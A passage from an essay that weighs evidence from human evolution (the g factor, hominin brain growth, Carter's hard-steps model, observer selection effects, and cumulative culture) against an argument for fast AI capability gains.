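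Kanazawa, in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), takes nearly the opposite view of the same period. He thinks ancestral life was so stable that people seldom had to think, but occasionally they faced a new problem, such as lightning setting fire to the bush near a camp or a drought destroying all the usual foods. In his view, general intelligence evolved as one more module, specialised for solving new problems. He argues that it matters so much today only because almost everything in modern life is new in evolutionary terms. If he is right, intelligent people should be better at novel problems but no better at ancient ones, such as detecting cheats or choosing a mate.

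*General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 70 versions of Wason's puzzle. The 112 participants were 16 to 18 years old and attended a selective college in Cambridge, England. Some rules concerned exchanges between people, some concerned physical danger, and some were arbitrary. Participants solved the social and safety problems more often and faster than the arbitrary ones, as Cosmides would expect. But those who did well on one type of problem also tended to do well on the others, and accuracy across all three types rose with general intelligence. Kanazawa could reply that a written puzzle on a computer is itself a novelty, whatever it is about. Even so, the results fit a combination of specialised and general mechanisms better than either alone.

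Kaufman and colleagues also doubt that fires and floods could have had the effect Kanazawa describes, because rare events exert little selective pressure. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, complains that both Kanazawa and Chiappe and MacDonald avoid the difficulty that selection needs recurring conditions, while novel problems by definition do not recur. He proposes that abstract relations recur even when the details differ. Fires and floods are different problems, but both require working out what causes what. A mechanism for learning about causes could have been useful in every generation, even if no two generations faced the same emergency.

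If selection did favour flexibility directly, humans are a weaker example of narrow training that generalised. They are still an example to some extent, since coping with droughts is very different from doing algebra.

### Old mechanisms and new tasks

Reuse, in which an old mechanism takes on a new task, may cover much of that distance. The standard example is reading, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain as "neuronal recycling". They suggest that learning to read takes over a part of the visual cortex whose original abilities already suit the task fairly well, such as recognising objects by their outlines. On this account, reuse lets a mind take on new tasks without any new biological mechanism, but only tasks that its existing parts can be adapted to.

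Reusing older abilities may still depend on a general one. Chiappe and MacDonald point out that children pick up speech without much effort but usually need years of practice and teaching to read well. Reading skill correlates with IQ at about 0.6 to 0.7. General intelligence also seems to matter most while people are learning a skill. In research that Chiappe and MacDonald cite, its effect disappeared with enough practice, as long as the task stayed much the same. General reasoning may therefore help people build a new skill from older abilities, and matter less once the skill is automatic.

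Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically, from secondary modules, which individuals acquire through learning. Reading is learned, yet an experienced reader cannot look at a word without reading it, as one would expect of an inherited module. A fast, specialised mechanism in an adult is therefore poor evidence that it evolved.

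Evolution may also reuse a mechanism by copying it. *Duplications and domain generality* proposes that separate copies of one mechanism can serve different domains, as a hotel may have the same kind of lock on every door. Detecting that two things are identical, for example, is useful in several domains. The mind would then look more unified than it is, because the copies would work alike even though improving one would not necessarily improve the others.

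### What the g factor measures

The main evidence for general intelligence in humans is that scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called g. Suppose that a large group of people take three tests, with these correlations between their scores (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one):

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
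|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Puzzles | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |

The simplest model treats each score as the sum of a part due to g and a part peculiar to that test:

score = (loading × g) + specific part

The loading is the correlation between the test and g. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. That makes it possible to work backwards from the table:

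vocabulary loading² = (0.48 × 0.40) ÷ 0.30 = 0.64

The vocabulary loading is therefore 0.8, and the same method gives 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for puzzles. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that g accounts for. The squares are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.25, which average about 0.42, so g accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in this example. Burkart and colleagues give around 40 per cent as typical for real tests.

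A calculation with only three tests is weak evidence for the model, because one factor can usually reproduce three positive correlations exactly. A fourth test allows a check. If a memory test had a correlation of 0.56 with vocabulary, its loading would be 0.7, and its correlation with arithmetic should be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A very different result would mean that one factor was not enough. In practice, psychologists use many tests and usually need several narrower factors as well as g.

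Even a model that fits well does not show that the brain has a single reasoning mechanism. In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006), Borsboom and Dolan object that Kanazawa confuses a difference between people with a mechanism inside them. They compare g to birth weight, which may affect health, athletic ability and the chance of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician might infer a common factor from those outcomes, and the factor would be real. But birth weight is a quantity that varies between babies and results from many different processes, not an organ that does anything.

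The size of g is a poor guide to how much of human thought is general. If everyone relied heavily on an equally good general reasoner, that reasoner would still produce no differences in test scores, and so no g.

Separate abilities can also produce a common factor. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests will be correlated if they draw on overlapping sets of small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, all equally important, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5 even though no ability is general. Burkart and colleagues describe another model, in which abilities start out independent in childhood and then help one another to grow. For instance, a child who reads well learns more words and can follow a mathematics textbook more easily. Common factors in AI systems' benchmark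 scores, likewise, may not reflect a general ability.

### Evidence from other animals

If a general mechanism evolved gradually, other animals should have some of it. Chiappe and MacDonald describe experiments in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens pulled up a length of string with their beaks, held it down with a foot and repeated this until they reached the meat. Each movement was familiar, but the sequence was new, and according to Heinrich the birds did not find the sequence by gradual trial and error. Chiappe and MacDonald also cite a study of rats in which a common factor accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in scores across five tests.

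Researchers have looked for a similar factor, usually written as a capital G, in differences between species. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of five behaviours in 62 primate species: innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food and deception. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single component explained 65 per cent of the variation. Species that scored high on it also tended to do better in laboratory tests, with a correlation of 0.48.

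Those percentages are less impressive than they look. Reader and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that captures the most variation. With five measures, the leading component always explains at least 20 per cent, even if the measures are unrelated. If all the correlations are equal, 65 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between any two behaviours, and 34 per cent would correspond to only 0.18. The primate behaviours also overlap, since a chimpanzee that fishes for termites with a stick is both using a tool and extracting hidden food. Species that scientists watch more will have more reports of every behaviour, although Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, found much the same factor after allowing for research effort.

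Burkart and colleagues reviewed this evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They warned that researchers still have to check, particularly in primates, that the statistical factor reflects reasoning and flexibility. A hungry or bold animal, for example, might do better on every test that offers food. Some critics argued that differences between species have separate causes from differences between individuals. Harmful mutations might make one monkey worse than another at many tasks, while a difference in brain anatomy might separate monkeys from apes. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues replied that estimates of g (between individuals) and G (between species) agree closely, with a correlation of 0.92, although this figure comes only from tests on which scores vary enough.

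*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier and colleagues, 2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tests. The average was about 0.19. If every test loaded equally on a common factor, that factor would account for about 19 per cent of the variation in scores, roughly half the usual figure for humans. The true figure may be higher, because animal tests are often unreliable, which lowers the measured correlations. Even so, the current evidence for a strong general factor within other species is weak.

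### A threshold or gradual gains

If one general mechanism explains human abilities, that gives some support to the case for a fast AI takeoff. A modest improvement in working memory, for example, might let a person follow longer plans in cooking, hunting and mathematics. AI developers might likewise find one missing component and see performance rise in many areas at once. There is less reason to expect this if human abilities are an accumulation of specialised parts. Each part would have its own evolutionary history, and AI systems might have to acquire the equivalents one after another.

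Whether human reasoning is general or specialised does not settle whether it improved suddenly or gradually. A general mechanism can improve slowly, with each small gain in memory or attention bringing a small gain in everything else. Specialised abilities can produce a sudden improvement if a task needs all of them. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step depends on a different ability, and the task fails if any step fails. If each ability works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the task succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Gradual improvement in every ability can therefore look like a leap to someone who sees only the final result.

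Kanazawa's theory suggests another way that a change could be sudden. A general ability that evolved for rare emergencies could have made little difference for a very long time, then become important because the world changed. The corresponding risk in AI would be a system whose general ability hardly showed on the tasks its developers had given it. Such a system would support the claim about breadth, but it would not show that the ability itself had appeared quickly.

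Even the theory of Cosmides and Tooby is compatible with a threshold. They suggest that specialised mechanisms contain a great deal of knowledge that became available for other purposes once people could reason about imagined situations. This reasoning depends on labels that keep track of where, when and for whom each piece of knowledge is true. If the labels came late, many old abilities could have become more useful at about the same time. Heinrich's ravens make a single step less likely, since they seem to have some ability to try out actions in their heads. But we can't tell from their success with string how much more a mind can do when it also has these labels.

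## How large, fast and improbable the change from ape to human was

The argument's third premise is that the change from ape to human took little evolutionary time and only modest changes to the brain. Evidence from skulls, brain tissue, stone tools and genomes supports somewhat different conclusions about this. The change may also have been a stroke of luck, in which case it would be a poor guide to what engineers should expect, however quick it was.

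### Brain volume and neuron counts

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers estimate their size from the space inside the skull. The table gives average volumes from Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, with approximate dates.

| Species | When it lived | Brain volume (cm³) | Multiple of a chimpanzee's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 350 | 0.95 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 446 | 1.2 |
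| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.6 million years ago | 624 | 1.7 |
| *Homo erectus* | From 1.9 million years ago | 991 | 2.7 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | From 700,000 years ago | 1,242 | 3.4 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,404 | 3.8 |
| *Homo sapiens* | From 300,000 years ago | 1,349 | 3.7 |

Brain volume rose a little less than fourfold, or just under two doublings, in seven million years, and most of the rise came in the last two million. It has since fallen. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the mean for *Homo sapiens* late in the Old Stone Age at 1,499 cm³, which is probably slightly larger than the mean today.

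Some hominins did well without a large brain. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the species made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cm³. This makes it harder to infer a species' abilities from the size of its skull.

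Volume is also a crude measure because some brains pack their neurons more densely than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count neurons. She dissolves brain tissue into a soup in which only the cell nuclei survive, stains the nuclei that belong to neurons, and counts those in small samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the average human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex.

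In rodents, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so volume rises faster than the neuron count. By Herculano-Houzel's estimate, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay roughly the same size, so a brain ten times as heavy has about ten times as many. The human brain fits this rule, so she calls it a scaled-up primate brain. A chimpanzee's cortex has perhaps 6 or 7 billion neurons, and a human's has two to three times as many. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, but its cortex has fewer than 6 billion neurons.

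These counts support the word "modest" in the third premise. Evolution seems to have scaled up an existing kind of brain, although the counts don't show how the neurons connect. Such a brain is unusual on a body of human size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compares hominin brain sizes with those predicted from body size, and reports that the gap widened at an accelerating rate.

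### Steady growth or sudden steps

According to the theory of punctuated equilibrium, species change little for most of their existence, and new traits appear in short bursts when one species splits off from another. If hominin brains grew that way, early and late members of a species should have had brains of about the same size.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this with 285 fossil skulls. They separated change over time within each species from differences between species, and allowed for body size and shared ancestry. They ran every analysis 1,000 times with different hominin family trees and fossil ages, because experts disagree about the tree and many of the ages. Brains grew over time within species, and the number of splits in a species' ancestry did not help predict its relative brain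 size. Growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. Yudkowsky, among others, treats the shape of the brain growth curve as a clue to the returns on extra intelligence.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about general ability (G). They compared eight models of how G changed across living and extinct primates. In the best one, change depended on the number of splits in the family tree, regardless of elapsed time. The largest rise followed the split between the gorilla lineage and the one that led to chimpanzees and humans. They date that split to about ten million years ago and call the rise since then a "ten-million-year explosion".

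Their evidence is weaker on this point. They had only one value for each species, so their results could not show growth within a species. Nobody can test an extinct ape, and they had no behavioural scores for humans, so they estimated G for both from brain volume, using the relationship they found in 68 other living primates. That relationship is unreliable among the apes. The gorilla has a brain of 490 cm³ and scores close to the primate average, while the chimpanzee, with 368 cm³, scores more than a standard deviation above it. A tufted capuchin monkey, with a brain of 67 cm³, outscores both the gorilla and the bonobo.

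Other researchers see large steps in brain size itself. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with several jumps, including an 80 per cent expansion when *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago. But *Homo erectus* lasted for well over a million years, and averaging all its skulls hides the small size of the early ones. Skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia, which many researchers assign to early *Homo erectus*, had brain volumes of only about 550 to 750 cm³.

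The apparent pattern of brain growth also depends on how researchers divide up time. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls and grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals. He found little growth from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little growth until 700,000 years ago, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. With intervals half as long, he could no longer distinguish the two growth phases from random change. Fitting a single straight line to all the skulls makes growth look steady over the whole period.

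Gingerich chose 100,000 years because the dates of hominin fossils are typically uncertain by about that much. A burst of growth that lasted 50,000 years, or 2,000 generations, could therefore go undetected in the fossil record. But the skulls rule out a single leap from an ape-sized brain to a human-sized one, because hominins with brains of intermediate size lived for more than a million years.

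### Tools and the disputed revolution

Stone tools changed even less steadily than brains. Toolmakers made Oldowan flakes for about 900,000 years before handaxes appeared, and then made handaxes for well over a million years. Later handaxes were better, but the basic design lasted for something like 50,000 generations. Brains grew considerably meanwhile, so either larger brains were useful for something other than improving tools, or the improvements were in materials that rot, such as wood and hide.

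Many archaeologists once thought that this long stability ended in a "human revolution" between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when cave paintings, figurines and finely worked bone tools appeared in Europe. The archaeologist Richard Klein suggested that a genetic change had reorganised the brain around 50,000 years ago. If he were right, the change from ape to human would include a jump in individual ability without an increase in brain size.

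In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea that modern human behaviour appeared in a sudden revolution. They argued that archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of modern humans in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. In Africa, they found that the supposed novelties had appeared in different places over more than 200,000 years, with blades and ground pigment coming early and carved bone points and long-distance trade in stone coming later. Later finds have mostly supported their view, including pieces of engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa that are about 77,000 years old.

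Genetic evidence makes Klein's date of 50,000 years ago harder to defend. The ancestors of the San people of southern Africa separated from most other human populations well before 100,000 years ago, yet the San have the same capacities for language, art and planning as everyone else. A mutation from 50,000 years ago would have had to spread between populations that had long been separate. Some African innovations also disappeared for thousands of years and then returned, which is easier to explain by changes in population or culture than by changes in the brain.

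### Genetic changes

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, and most of these differences probably have no effect. Geneticists have searched for differences that are active in the developing cortex. Two of the best-studied candidates, NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B, began as accidental partial copies of older genes.

The cortex grows from stem cells. A stem cell can divide to make more stem cells, or it can begin producing neurons, which do not divide. If the pool of stem cells doubles with every round of division, each extra round also doubles the number of neurons it can eventually make. A mutation that only delays the switch to making neurons can therefore greatly enlarge the brain.

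NOTCH2NL seems to cause such a delay. Teams led by Ian Fiddes and Ikuo Suzuki reported in 2018 that it keeps human cortical stem cells dividing longer, and that working versions arose roughly three to four million years ago. ARHGAP11B, which is about five million years old, increases the number of another kind of stem cell. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put this gene into marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is nearly smooth. The fetuses developed a larger, folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been cleverer.

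A few mutations of this kind could perhaps account for much of the increase in size, but not for its timing, because both genes appeared a million years or more before the main growth began. A larger brain also needs more food, a longer childhood and a wide enough birth canal, and it has to work properly. People with an extra copy of the stretch of chromosome that contains NOTCH2NL tend to have large heads, but many also have developmental delays. The steady growth that Püschel and colleagues found within species seems more likely to have come from many small genetic changes than from two or three large ones.

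### Ability, impact and the choice of clock

A sudden increase in what humans did to the world need not reflect a sudden increase in what each human could do. A river may rise by the same few centimetres every hour for a day but flood the town in only one of those hours, and someone who looked only at the damage would think that something unusual had happened to the river.

Human impact has grown far more quickly than human brains. The philosopher David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gives a human population of perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago and more than eight billion today. That is about 14 or 15 doublings in a period when brains did not grow overall, against fewer than two doublings of brain volume in the previous seven million years. Measuring impact by energy use or the weight of things people have built would give an even steeper curve. For evidence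 about minds, advocates have to rely on skulls and tools, which show slower and smaller changes.

Whether even those changes count as quick depends on the timescale. The table uses 25-year generations and an age of 3.7 billion years for life.

| Period | Years | Generations | Share of the history of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the split from chimpanzees | 7 million | 280,000 | 0.19% |
| Since brain growth resumed | 700,000 | 28,000 | 0.02% |
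| Since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 | 12,000 | 0.008% |
| Since farming began | 11,000 | 440 | 0.0003% |

The last column would make any recent species look sudden, not only humans. Klotz points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and uses this to question whether general intelligence is much of an evolutionary success.

Generations are a better unit for judging how hard natural selection had to work. Gingerich calculates that, over 3.2 million years, brain size increased by an average of about 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. One standard deviation is about a tenth of the size of the brain, or 130 grams today, so this comes to roughly 0.014 grams per generation, less than the weight of a grain of rice. He also estimates how far brain size typically moved, up or down, from one generation to the next. His figure is about 0.15 standard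 deviations, or 20 grams, which is normal for animals that biologists have studied in the field. If every step had gone upwards, the entire increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations:

13.3 standard deviations ÷ 0.152 per generation ≈ 87 generations ≈ 2,200 years

The one-generation figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured hominin brains from parent to child. Even if the figure is several times too high, selection could have enlarged brains far faster than it did. Presumably the drawbacks of a larger brain nearly always cancelled its benefits.

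The change from ape to human can also be measured by how much neural activity it took. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. Humans before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸, or less than one ten-millionth of the total. Hominins have existed for less than one per cent of the time since nervous systems appeared, so their brains account for less than a billionth of all the neural activity in evolution so far. By this measure the change took remarkably little, but it started from apes, which took the rest of animal evolution to produce.

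### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Even if the change from ape to human was small, and fast by every measure of time, it may still have been improbable. It happened on the only planet anyone has examined, but people could not have found themselves on a planet where it failed to happen. This bias is called an observer selection effect. Similarly, climbers at a summit can all report that it is possible to get there, whether the climb is easy or kills nearly everyone who tries it.

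Shulman and Bostrom apply this to an argument they attribute to the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so the problem cannot be extremely difficult and engineers should be able to solve it before long. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, there is no such path, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces human-level brains. In either universe, every civilisation would find that its own ancestors had evolved them.

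How much the human case should count depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a universe has a million planets with life. If intelligence evolves easily, half of them produce a civilisation, and if it rarely evolves, only one does. Before considering the evidence, someone thinks both possibilities are equally likely.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's existence favours theories on which more observers exist. The easy theory has 500,000 times as many civilisations, so the odds become 500,000 to 1 in its favour. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if they were randomly chosen from the observers who exist. Under both theories, all of these observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the finding favours neither theory and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

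The first assumption preserves the evolutionary argument, but without using any fossil evidence. Many philosophers are suspicious of it because it would equally favour any theory on which the universe is full of people. Under the alternatives, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. They also conclude that the record rules out many specific ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, so the argument should still raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

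The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved, so when it evolved, how smoothly, and how many times something similar happened in other animals can still be evidence. For example, the gradual growth of hominin brains over the last two million years fits a smooth path better than a single enormous fluke. This evidence is limited, since brain volume could have grown smoothly while the ability that mattered arrived by luck.

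### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter inferred from the timing of human evolution that it had to pass through one or more hard steps. Humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. The pace of evolution seemed to have nothing to do with how long stars burn, so if intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should have found themselves on a much younger planet. If it usually took far longer than the Sun will last, it would evolve on only a few planets, and mostly late. Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

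A fairground game shows how this works. A player has one hour to win two games of chance, and can start the second only after winning the first. The first takes ten hours to win on average and the second takes a hundred. The chance of winning both within the hour is about 1 in 2,000:

(1/10 × 1/100) ÷ 2 = 1/2,000

The few who win both games within the hour finish the first after about 20 minutes and the second after about 40, on average, with 20 minutes to spare. They spend no longer on the second game, even though it is ten times as hard. Each win is so unlikely that it is about equally likely to come at any moment in the hour, and the sample excludes everyone who took longer. So the time a hard step took on a successful planet is almost no evidence of how hard the step was.

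The same reasoning gives a rough way to count the steps. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ, and successful planets complete the last one, on average, after this share of the available time:

share of time used = n ÷ (n + 1)

With Carter's original figures, humans arrived after about 46 per cent of the available time, close to the 50 per cent expected with one hard step. Scientists now expect the biosphere to fail long before the Sun does. If the biosphere has about one billion years left, humans arrived after 82 per cent of the available time, which fits four or five steps. If it has 1.9 billion, the share is 71 per cent, which fits two or three. The estimated number of steps therefore depends heavily on how long the biosphere is forecast to last, and a single planet could easily be far from the average.

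*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most often proposed candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, which is close to the roughly 0.93 billion expected for five hard steps in 5.6 billion years.

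It is much less good for the part of the story that matters here. Suppose that the last hard step began with the split from chimpanzees and took seven million years. If the model is right, very few successful planets would complete it so quickly:

5 steps × 7 million years ÷ 5.6 billion years ≈ 0.6%

It would be unsurprising for an easy step to take that long, so the speed of the change is some evidence that going from ape to human was not very hard, even after allowing for the selection effect. A defender of the model could measure from an earlier date, since apes with brains of around 300 cm³ already lived in Europe some ten million years ago. Measuring from 20 million years ago raises the figure to about 2 per cent. It is also somewhat unfair to choose a short interval after looking at the record and then remark on how short it is.

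### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. Carter assumed that nothing could have delayed an easy process for billions of years, but they argue that conditions on Earth did. People need a little over half of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have survived only during the last 9 per cent of the planet's history. That habitable period has a billion years left, so humans appeared less than a third of the way through it.

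There were no humans two billion years ago because the air had too little oxygen. Oxygen levels explain less about why no species before humans developed radio technology in the past 400 million years, when the air had enough, and nothing about why one African ape changed when the others did not.

The other main evidence for hard steps is that some events seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this evidence. The first is that earlier examples may have died out without trace. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. Then they learned that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had done something very similar within the last 140 million years. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago,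 we would not know they had existed.

The first success can also prevent a second by taking all the available space. This may apply to humans, who shared the world with Neanderthals until about 40,000 years ago and may have helped to eliminate them. Toolmaking apes might therefore evolve fairly easily, with only one species left because it eliminated its competitors. But Neanderthals were so closely related to modern humans that they hardly count as an independent attempt. Mills and colleagues say that they have not refuted Carter's model. They suggest testing it by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If the early steps were easy, oxygen should be common on the older planets.

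### Crows and octopuses

Convergent evolution is the evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. It is especially useful evidence here because the selection effect doesn't produce it. People were bound to find that their own lineage was intelligent, but intelligence didn't also have to evolve in some birds and molluscs.

Crows make and use tools, and octopuses use tools and solve puzzles. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny worm that could do neither. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* adds parrots, whales and dolphins to the list, and says their brains grew larger and more complex about 20 million years before hominin brains did. If complex cognition required an extraordinary accident, it would be unlikely to have evolved so many times on one planet.

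In separate slides, Shulman lists three ways to interpret this. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. There may instead be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow, octopus or chimpanzee and that of a human. Or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, so that all its clever descendants benefited from the same luck. This last possibility is hard to rule out, because every animal with a brain inherited the basic machinery of neurons from much the same source.

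The choice between the first two depends on how different crows and humans are. Mills and colleagues stress that tool use, problem solving and following another's gaze all occur in other species, and that anthropologists struggle to name one ability that only humans have. If they are right, there was no separate last step that could have been hard. But parrots and dolphins have had large brains for about three times as long as hominins have existed, and none has developed farming or writing. Dolphins have no hands and octopuses rarely live more than a few years, so the obstacle may have been something other than the difficulty of evolving a better brain.

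## How much of the human advantage comes from culture

Dolphins and parrots may lack farming and writing partly because each generation keeps so little of what the last one learned. People keep a great deal and improve it over generations, until no individual could have invented it alone. This accumulated knowledge is called cumulative culture. The more of human success it explains, the weaker the argument's fourth premise, that much of the gain lay in individual minds.

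Stout and Hecht divide explanations of human culture into two groups. In "individual cognition" accounts, evolution made people more intelligent, so they invented more and could master harder skills. In "cultural evolution" accounts, evolution made people unusually good at learning from one another, and accumulated knowledge produced most of the remaining human advantage.

### A toolkit that nobody could reinvent

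The case for culture starts with the argument by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, that even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools no individual could invent alone. Their main example is the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, who had no wood to burn. They used soapstone lamps that burned seal fat to heat their snow houses, cook, and melt ice for water. To get the fat, a hunter had to wait beside a seal's breathing hole and strike with a harpoon made of several parts. To survive the wait, he needed clothing made from caribou skins, which someone had to cure, cut and stitch with handmade needles and thread. Hunting the caribou took a bow. A newcomer who worked out only one of these things would still have frozen or starved.

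Sir John Franklin's expedition in the 1840s came close to testing how much human survival depends on culture. It spent two winters trapped in Arctic ice, the second at King William Island, where Inuit have lived for at least 700 years. The explorers had the same cognitive abilities as the Inuit, but they all died of starvation and scurvy. The test was imperfect because the expedition had to feed more than 100 men, far more than an Inuit hunting party. Having more time to learn might not have helped, though, since explorers without provisions could die in their first winter before they learned how to survive there.

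People who trust their own judgement sometimes even do worse than people who copy faithfully. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough leaching and toasting make it edible, but if any cyanide remains, even an amount too small to taste does serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step would save time and notice nothing wrong, and so could reasonably conclude that the step was unnecessary.

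If nobody designs such things, they have to develop gradually. European shipbuilders took more than five centuries to work out the modern ship's rudder, and Boyd and colleagues think the hinged version probably combined a Norse rudder with the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors. Cultural change is still much faster than genetic change. Charles Perreault compared 573 changes in the archaeological record, such as in the dimensions of pots and houses, with changes in fossil bones. Per generation, the artefacts changed about 50 times as fast, which helps to explain how human impact could grow so much while brains did not.

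### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

If humans are mainly better learners than other apes, the difference should appear before schooling and written language have had much effect. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children should have led on every task if humans simply had more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if their advantage lay in learning from others.

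| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved and choosing the larger of two amounts. Children and chimpanzees had the same average score but different strengths. Chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to get a reward that was out of reach (74 per cent against 23). Children were better at judging which tool would work and at telling from a noise where the reward was. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts,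 which would be a broader advantage than a talent for culture.

In the social learning task, subjects watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it themselves. The result is striking, but it came from only three trials per subject, and the task makes up a third of the social score. Without this task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on that score shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

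Critics can also object that the comparison was unfair to the apes. A human ran every test, so only the children were dealing with their own species, and they also had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the other party was a human or an ape. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain their low scores, though they could still have found humans hard to read.

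A later study addressed this objection by using demonstrators of each subject's own species. *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans* reports that two-year-olds copied reliably, even when they saw only a failed attempt or the end result. Apes showed some copying after a full demonstration, but only in one of two sets of tasks and only when the researchers pooled all the trials.

How captive apes are raised also affects how well they learn from others. Apes that people have raised and trained intensively generally do better than apes in ordinary captive groups, and apes kept in isolation do worst. Henrich and Tennie think well-kept groups with little human training are the best available guide to wild apes. But a young wild chimpanzee may spend years watching its mother crack nuts, which a test lasting a few hours can't reproduce.

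Age may be the most serious difficulty for the argument from evolution. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains were still growing. The two groups' similar scores on physical tasks therefore do not show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees would reason equally well without culture. Some of what people gain after the age of two must come from their culture, and some presumably comes from further brain growth, but nobody can raise children without a culture to find out how much comes from each.

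### How better copying accumulates

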